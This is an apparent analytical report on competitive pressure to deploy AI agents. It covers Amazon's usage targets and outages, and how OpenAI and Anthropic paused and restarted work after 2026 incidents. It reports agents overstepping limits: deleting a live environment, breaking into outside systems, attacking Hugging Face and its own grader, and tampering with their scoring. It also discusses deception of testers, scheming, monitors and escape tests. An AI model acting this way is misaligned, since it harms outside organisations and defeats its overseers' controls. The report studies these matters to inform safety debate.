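Suppose there are n teams, and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added to the risk of disaster for nothing. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

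s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first advanced AI, where taking fewer precautions makes a team more likely to win but also makes disaster more likely. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, which means full precautions. Here µ is how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions in deciding who wins, n is the number of teams, and e is enmity, or how much each team minds another team winning. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity among the five falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

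The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for better-informed teams give higher risks. These are the chances of disaster with µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

It is dangerous for competing teams to know how strong they and their rivals are, because they can then tell when taking risks would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead.

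More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The race can also be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, if enmity is low and skill matters little.

The two payroll firms can share a market, and a leak at one doesn't ruin the other, so they aren't in this kind of race. The model also leaves out courts and customers, which could punish a team for taking risks. It fits AI companies better if they expect whichever one first builds a much more powerful system to gain a lasting advantage.

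### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) asks why anyone would use an AI system that might seek power against human wishes. He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them.

Carlsmith first argues that companies have commercial reasons to be cautious. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see constant fatal crashes. Likewise, a company would have trouble selling cleaning robots that it couldn't stop from killing cats. Failures are also expensive for the companies responsible. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

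He concludes that people are unlikely to deliberately deploy a system that is obviously useless or out of control. He worries more about systems that behave well enough to be attractive. The people deciding whether to deploy such a system may not know it is dangerous, or they may suspect the danger but expect to contain the harm or to profit before it happens. He then describes four things that make a bad decision more likely.

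A company may gain from a deployment that is bad for society, as a polluter gains from burning coal, because others bear some of the harm. Each deployment may add only a little risk, but the risks add up. A company may also release its system now, instead of spending another six months on safety, because a competitor is close behind. This puts pressure on the competitor to do the same.

The risk also rises with the number of actors. Even if most are careful, a few may be overconfident, care less about strangers or work where laws are weak. For example, if 100 companies decide independently and each has a 2% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is about 87%.

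Carlsmith thinks people may use AI systems they strongly suspect of being dangerous, because they want what the systems can do. He compares this to scientists engineering chimpanzees to be cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees are willing to design vaccines and help politicians win elections in return for food and entertainment, but would take power if they saw a good chance. During a pandemic, there would be strong pressure to let them work on a vaccine, and politicians who refused their help might lose to those who accepted it.

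Finally, a system might deceive the people testing it. If it has goals that it could pursue better after deployment, it has a reason to behave well until then. The tests could then show that it knows what people want, but not that it would keep doing it once deployed.

Today's agents illustrate the first three factors, though usually without any attempt to seize power. When an anonymous operator's agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, almost all of the harm fell on Shambaugh rather than the operator. Anyone can download OpenClaw, so its safety depends partly on its least careful users. Jason Lemkin kept using Replit after its agent deleted his database, because he was getting so much useful software from it.

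Lemkin's choice also shows a limit to the comparison with planes. People keep using agents that visibly fail because they can usually repair the damage. Carlsmith's caution about obvious failures applies best when a failure would be catastrophic.

The deception he describes mainly concerns more capable systems, since an agent would have to recognise that it was being tested and behave well so that it would be deployed. The failures that operators commonly report, such as deleted files and ignored instructions, don't require that ability.

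### When the person who sets the pace doesn't bear the risk

So far, this report has treated each firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, a manager may set a target for using AI, an engineer may decide whether to let an agent act, and customers may suffer if it fails.

Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to let an agent change a live system. Using the agent would save the company $1,000 of work, but she sees a 2% chance that it will cause an outage costing $100,000. The company should want her to refuse, because it would lose an average of $2,000 to save $1,000. But she thinks that if she refuses, she will miss her team's usage target and have a 5% chance of losing a $10,000 bonus, an expected loss of $500. If an outage would earn her a reprimand she would pay $5,000 to avoid, her expected loss from running the agent is only $100. So she runs it, even though she has judged the risk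 correctly and doesn't trust the agent.

Some evidence suggests that managers push people to produce work faster than they can check it. *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, a TechSpot article, repeats accounts that engineers gave The New York Times in 2025. The engineers said that managers had shortened deadlines and that some teams had to produce as much code as before with half as many developers. In 2026, an Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". People also reviewed a smaller share of changes at the company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output.

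People who save time by using AI may also leave others to fix what it produces. An engineer at a London software company told Nolan that junior or less technical staff had used AI to build things that often broke, and that better-paid senior engineers then had to fix them, which cancelled out the time saved.

Most of these accounts come from unnamed employees, who may be unusually unhappy, so we can't use them to estimate how many people deploy agents before they feel ready. Some employees resist the pressure. Coulter (2026) spoke to more than 15 Amazon employees about AI writing tools for *Writing Crystalized Thinking At Amazon. Is AI Muddying It?* One said managers "grilled" the team at every meeting about whether they were using the tools. Another distrusted the output and preferred to write documents unaided. A writing tool may be easier to avoid than an agent the whole team relies on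 to meet its deadlines.

### Amazon's usage targets

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked employees by token use on internal leaderboards, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. Some employees responded by running agents on pointless tasks to raise their scores. They used an in-house platform called MeshClaw, which can start code deployments, sort email and work in Slack, Tom's Hardware reports. An agent with that access can do damage even when its task is worthless, so a company whose employees run agents only for the score takes on risk and gets nothing in return.

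Amazon told employees that their token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several believed that managers looked at them anyway.

Amazon's retail division also had targets for speed. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* describes an internal document that Business Insider obtained. About 60% of retail engineering teams had adopted the company's AI practices by February 2026, and Amazon expected 80% to do so. It wanted most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams aimed for a tenfold increase in output. Engineers objected to top-down orders and unclear measures of success, and Amazon said it would rely more on collaboration than on strict mandates.

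Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A manager can easily count tokens or releases, but tracing a failure to an unread change made months earlier is much harder.

Other companies had similar problems. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an employee at Meta built a leaderboard ranking about 85,000 workers by token use. The leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, about 700 million per worker, before Meta took it down. Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce were also wasting tokens to meet what they saw as targets.

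Managers have a reason to encourage the use of agents. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive, although he thought that rewarding use for its own sake was unhealthy. A usage target can get people to try a useful agent they would otherwise ignore. It becomes a problem when employees have to keep using an agent they have tried and found unsafe.

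Amazon has since moved partly towards that view. It closed its token leaderboard in May and in October published guidance that called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Under the guidance, engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI should explain why to a manager, and this is treated as good judgement. But managers may still use the measures with care, and are encouraged to look at the people who use AI least and most. An engineer who avoids agents may therefore still have to defend that choice.

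The objections Osmonbekov reports are mainly about cost, needless complexity and the quality of work. Someone could halve their token use because of them and still approve every action without reading it.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped working for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the outage told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the software ran. A senior AWS employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable", and said engineers had let the agent work without intervening.

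Amazon denied that AI caused the outage. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it.

They also disagree about a second outage. The Decoder reports that employees told the newspaper it involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

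The two accounts of the December outage agree more than the headlines suggest, since both describe access that was too broad. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the newspaper's article, adds Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. They also said engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes but hadn't needed it in these two cases.

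Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment. But its account doesn't explain why Kiro deleted it, and a person might have looked for a less drastic fix. User error and AI error are also hard to separate when the user's error was giving the agent too much freedom. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague to review access to live systems, which should help prevent such mistakes by both people and agents.

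We don't know whether pressure to use AI contributed. Employees told the Financial Times about the 80% target, but nobody has shown that the engineer used Kiro to meet it. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* argues that under such a target, employees get the blame when AI fails, rather than the managers who pushed for it. If so, employees have more reason to be careful without managers having any more reason to relax the target.

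### The March 2026 outages

In March 2026, Amazon called engineers in its retail business to a meeting about a series of outages. According to a Financial Times report that OSnews quotes, a briefing note referred to "Gen-AI assisted changes", and its list of contributing factors included new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". This comes closer than the Kiro outage to showing that a company used AI before it was ready. But Nolan says someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, and it isn't clear whether they did so because it was wrong or embarrassing.

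Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved code that AI had written. Fortune (2026) reports that in that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user's error have too wide an effect. The agent's advice seems to have at least contributed, although the engineer could have checked it and the company could have limited the damage.

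### Whether reliability wins customers

A company can also gain customers by being more careful than its rivals. The two-firm game leaves this out because its clients choose mainly on price. Suppose clients worth 5 would move from a loose firm to a restrained one. If only one firm was loose, it would then make 9 instead of 14, and its restrained rival would make 9 instead of 4. Each firm would earn more by being restrained, whether its rival was restrained (10 instead of 9) or loose (9 instead of 7).

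Carlsmith himself notes that drug companies compete fiercely and can gain a great deal by being first, yet they don't all abandon safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have set a high enough minimum standard for safety. Whether the same happens with AI depends on how well those pressures work in practice, and he points to climate change as a case where they have not worked well enough.

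Amazon sells AI agents to its cloud customers as well as using them itself, so it has good reason to care about its reputation for reliability. This may help explain why it added safeguards after a small outage, and it also gives Amazon a reason to deny that AI was to blame. Quinn (2026), who comments on AWS, mocked the company in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* for publishing two rebuttals to the Financial Times within three weeks.

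Some companies seemed to become more cautious in the summer of 2026, judging by a small VentureBeat poll, but they may have been worried about their own systems rather than their customers.

Companies can win customers by being reliable most easily when customers can tell which companies are reliable. Airline passengers hear about crashes, but a payroll firm's clients can't see how its staff supervise an agent. A large client could demand an audit, but a small one would probably have to rely on the firm's record. Since data leaks are rare, a careful firm and a careless one would probably both have clean records for years, and clients might reasonably choose the cheaper one.

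## AI companies that run models they have warned about

AI companies know far more about their models than a payroll firm that buys an agent does, because they test each model for dangerous abilities. They also publish much of what they find. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in response, then resumed most of it.

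AI companies also use their own models, often unreleased ones, for their own work, a practice called internal deployment. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) describes one that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then the strongest model Anthropic offered to outsiders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls catastrophic harm from customers' use "unlikely compared with internal usage", at least for the kinds of misalignment the company knows about or expects only in some situations.

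### What the companies gain

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post, it said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

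AI has sped up research less than one might expect from the 80%. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. The two figures are compatible. If a researcher spent half her time writing code and Claude saved her four-fifths of that half, she would finish her work in 60% of the original time, or about 1.7 times as fast.

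OpenAI's staff use GPT-6.2 Sol as their everyday model, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry.

A better payroll agent saves the owner of a payroll firm some hours, but a better research agent also helps an AI company build its next model. Delaying its use therefore sets back both the current work and everything that builds on it. These gains also impress investors, so there is reason to treat the companies' own figures with some caution. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record.

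### Their stated reasons for continuing

OpenAI explained its position in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), after a model that could work on one problem for days behaved in unwanted ways. It begins with the usefulness of such models, which "can solve difficult, open-ended problems". The persistence that makes them useful also gives them more chances to do something unwanted, so an operator who removed it would lose the usefulness along with the added risk.

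OpenAI mainly argues that it has to use a model to find out how the model fails. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," it writes, so it starts with limited, closely watched use, pauses when something goes wrong, and turns the failure into a new test before giving more people access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas today's are an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

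This is the same reasoning as the payroll owner's three-month trial, and it has the same limits. She ran her trial on copies of old records, so a failure would have wasted only fees and time. Learning from failures works well if the first failure of each kind does little harm and the company can reverse it. OpenAI had a mild failure it couldn't reverse when its model published some results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly took the results down, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

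Unlike OpenAI's July post, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) mentions rivals. It calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

That last reason depends on how large the risk is. Anthropic has published more of its reasoning about this than most operators write down.

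### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

In its August report, Anthropic says the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is "low". It also calls the expected harm low for severe misalignment that it hasn't found and that would appear only in certain situations. It considers undiscovered severe misalignment that affects most of what a model does "very unlikely", and says that if it existed, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

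The estimated risk depends on which probabilities the words stand for. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that the model is pervasively misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 75% chance that the safeguards would stop such a model's plans. The chance of a pervasively misaligned model whose plans the safeguards fail to stop is then 1% × 25%, or 0.25%. If the words mean 5% and 55%, the chance is 5% × 45%, or 2.25%, which is nine times as high. Most people would probably accept either reading.

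If a harm can be measured in money, a company might not stop even at the higher figure. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage would be $500 billion and its chance is 1% a year, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at about $1.3 trillion in early winter, so even if it had to pay for all the damage, it could on average gain more than it lost by continuing. If the catastrophe were many times larger, the company would still lose no more than everything it owns, like the payroll firm with $600,000.

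The true risk may be higher than Anthropic's rating. The company raised the rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report covers the period up to 15 July, and Anthropic began searching its test records for break-ins only on 23 July. It found three and, in a later analysis of them, conceded that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

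The rating also assumes that safeguards are on and that someone notices when they fail. The article's headline refers to the eleven months, until April 2026, when filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons weren't running on contractors' chats. The office of US Rep. Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three break-ins happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The search began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

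Some evidence also supports Amodei's view that the risk depends on how carefully a company trains its models. Anthropic's researchers suspected that models become reckless when they can earn rewards in training by cheating. To test this, they trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that previous models had cheated on or could have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the resulting model attacked other organisations' systems in simulations and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations. But Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and the released models had already broken into real systems.

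### Thresholds that don't stop a release

Both companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance. These resemble the limits on severe harm that an ordinary operator might adopt, but crossing one mostly means the company has to add safeguards. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "critical" for cyberattacks and "high" for biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. InfoCity reports that OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT Plus can use both models.

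Such a threshold can still reduce harm, since the company might not have added the filters without it. But people who hear that a model has reached the "critical" level may assume that the company has not released it.

The companies can also revise their thresholds. In the August report, Anthropic lists changes to two of its own, one for the automation of AI research and one for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Companies may have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as a test that has become too easy to measure anything. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a justified revision from the normalisation of deviance that preceded the Challenger launch, since in both cases the people closest to the danger decide that the old limit was too strict.

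### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI's first pause, before the attack on Hugging Face, stopped internal use of its long-running model. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. OpenAI's staff wrote new tests based on what had happened and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. Summer Yue had lost her emails because of a similar weakness in remembering instructions. The staff also built a monitor that examines a whole session, instead of one action at a time, and can halt the work until the user has looked at it.

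To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access. The test was fairly easy, though, because the staff had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. The monitor may miss other kinds of failure.

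By 20 July, several weeks after the restart, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. Suppose its staff had run 3,000 sessions by then. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one serious case in 1,000 sessions. If use then grew to 10,000 sessions a week, that rate would mean ten serious cases a week.

The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack happened during a test, not while the agents were helping staff, so the announcement didn't contradict the previous day's. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

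Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "our most aligned model" and cites a test based on the Hugging Face attack. Researchers gave models a difficult or impossible task and counted how often the models went beyond what they were authorised to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This was a large improvement on the failure OpenAI had just suffered, but it didn't show how later models would behave. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its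 researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

By then, OpenAI had paused again. On about 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet because of a configuration error, and the company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It said there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that took more effort.

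OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, said they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its main safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

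### Anthropic's pauses and restarts

Anthropic had interrupted its work several times before it learned of the break-ins. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after the model began to game its rewards. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

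These efforts covered training and everyday use better than testing. "What this work missed was evaluations," Anthropic wrote, especially those that other organisations ran for it. Reviewers also dismissed some automatic warnings about training tasks as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in use for longer than they should have been. The company was creating tasks faster than its staff could examine them, so the reviewers may have faced the same problem as a programmer with 200 approval prompts a day.

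On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further incident with an Anthropic model on 4 August. The models were running without their usual restrictions on cyberattacks so that testers could measure their abilities. Anthropic blames weak security, along with the models' recklessness (a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task) and what it calls their "motivated reasoning". In one case, according to the letter from Casar's office, the model correctly reasoned that an action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that they must be simulated.

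Of the causes described earlier, this falls somewhere between an overeager action and misalignment. The agent was trying to finish its assigned task, but it seems to have valued finishing above avoiding harm to outsiders. Anthropic had written in March that it did not see misalignment in practice.

Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own cyber tests, and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Meanwhile, it added a check that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk training tasks stayed on hold until someone could review them or Anthropic had a better check for them.

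On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next major model from November to January. This time, no incident had prompted the delay. He said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from model development to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

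### Where both companies stood in December 2026

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training the most capable models | Under way again since 1 October | Next major run due in January, at least six weeks late |
| Internal use of advanced models | Under way again since 1 October | Continues, after a period of limited use for one model |
| Models on sale | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, and older models |

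It is unclear whether Anthropic was still holding back new models. Amodei wrote that it had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats this and the training delay as one six-week pause, but Rojas describes them as separate steps. If Rojas is right, the release pause could have ended before the November launches, or it could apply to a stronger model that nobody outside the company has seen.

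Anthropic also decided not to use a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable AI during its first 14 days. This is the most direct limit that either company has placed on internal deployment, because it delays the use that benefits the company most. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of more than 60 days, which is more than four times as long.

### Would catching a model persuade its developer to stop?

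In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, imagined a company whose models already do most of its research and which catches one of them clearly trying to escape. Some people would want to shut the model down at once. Others would reply that AI models do strange things all the time, and that one attempt doesn't prove the model has a lasting hidden goal. They would add that the model is extremely useful and that less careful rivals would catch up during a shutdown. Shlegeris wasn't confident that the people who wanted a shutdown would win.

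He and his colleagues had called the alternative the "catch-then-shut-down plan". In Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed*, they think it is plausible that developers will adopt the plan, and acknowledge that it might sound like an absurdly weak thing to ask.

The events of 2026 don't match either forecast exactly. Both companies stopped quickly when they learned of serious incidents, and OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for October, so AI companies can pause without a disaster. But the pauses in training and use that have ended lasted days or weeks, and each company restarted once it had repaired the faults it had found. OpenAI's treatment of the long-running model departs most clearly from catch-then-shut-down. After the model repeatedly acted outside its limits, OpenAI retrained it, watched it more closely and put it back to work.

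Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* made a prediction that has held up better. It suggests that a developer might keep using a model it knows is scheming, which means secretly working against its developer while appearing to cooperate, even when continuing to use it is unjustified. But the developer would plausibly put a much larger share of its resources into reducing the danger. Both companies did move staff and money to safety in 2026, although neither has said it caught a model scheming.

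The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Anthropic agents that broke into other organisations were, by the companies' accounts, trying too hard to succeed at a task. A company can hope to train that out of a model, or to contain it, and then test whether it worked. If a model were hiding its goals, good behaviour after retraining would be much weaker evidence that the retraining had worked, because the model might only have learned to hide them better. Restarting it would be far more dangerous, and we haven't seen what either company would do in that case.

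Stopping also delayed AI companies less in 2026 than it would in the future that Shlegeris described. If a company's research goes 1.5 times as fast with its own models, it loses 10 days of progress when it stops using them for 30 days, because it does only what would have taken 20 days with them. If the models make research ten times as fast, it loses 27 days, and a rival that keeps using its models gains almost a month on it. The companies' willingness to stop for two weeks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what they would do once their models did most of the research.

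Even so, the pauses may make later ones easier, because staff now know how to stop a training run and what they have to fix before restarting, and investors have seen that the company survives a pause. But after many successful restarts, everyone could also come to believe that restarting is safe.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must add as its models become more dangerous. It used to include a promise to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

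Suppose two equally advanced companies both follow the new rule. Neither has a lead, so neither pauses, even if both believe their safeguards are inadequate. Under the old promise, both would have paused. The two payroll firms were in the same trap, except that here each company announces in advance that it won't be the first to hold back.

A reasonable defence of the change is that if a careful company stops alone, it loses influence and less careful ones set the pace, so the world may be no safer. Anthropic has also since delayed its next model, although its policy may not have required it to. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as "currently winning" the race, so the delay is also what one would expect from a company that pauses only when it can do so without falling behind.

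### The staff letter and Amodei's essays

In August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that a company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but that preventing a race to the bottom requires an arrangement among companies and governments that outsiders can verify. It wanted the industry to adopt one "as soon as possible".

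Amodei's September essay turned this into a plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that others could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Their governments would help, since competition law may forbid some agreements. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

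He wrote then because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which he thought could outrun people's ability to control it, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that misaligned agents could work together. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Anthropic's own delay is six weeks, and on his account companies can gain the rest of that time only by slowing down together.

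Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported the essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would limit the harm from customers' use but not from internal deployment, which Anthropic considers the likelier source of a catastrophe. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

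### Is the competitive argument self-serving?

Some critics think the argument about rivals mainly helps the company that makes it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he points out that Amodei's company was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares. He asks why the industry should police itself at all. Alberto mentions people who read the September essay as marketing for the share sale, although he prefers to take Amodei at his word. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay, from January, "reads as a positioning statement".

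An argument can be correct even if it benefits the company making it, so the critics' point is mainly a reason to look for independent evidence. Amodei's support for binding rules is weak evidence either way, because a company that sincerely feared a race and a market leader that wanted to stay ahead would both want rules that slowed everyone. Sacrifices that a company makes alone are better evidence. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after listing its shares, when it had a strong reason to please investors. However, nobody outside the company knows how much the delay will hurt it, and Amodei says that smaller research projects will recover some of the time.

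In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but he objects to its strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the Race to the Top, and that this encourages its rivals to join both races.

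They disagree about how Anthropic affects its rivals, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that without Anthropic, its rivals would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that Anthropic's own models add 1%. If Anthropic's example persuades the rivals to take more care and cuts their risk to 3%, the total falls to about 4%, and the world is safer with Anthropic in the race. If the competition also makes the rivals hurry, so that their risk falls only to 4.5%, the total is about 5.5%, and the world would have been safer without Anthropic.

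OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, days after Anthropic's, is a fairly good example of the first effect, although OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people after the Hugging Face attack. The second effect is harder to see, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without a strong competitor. Amodei concedes that it exists, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to give up some of its lead, since it could then set an example without pushing the others as hard.
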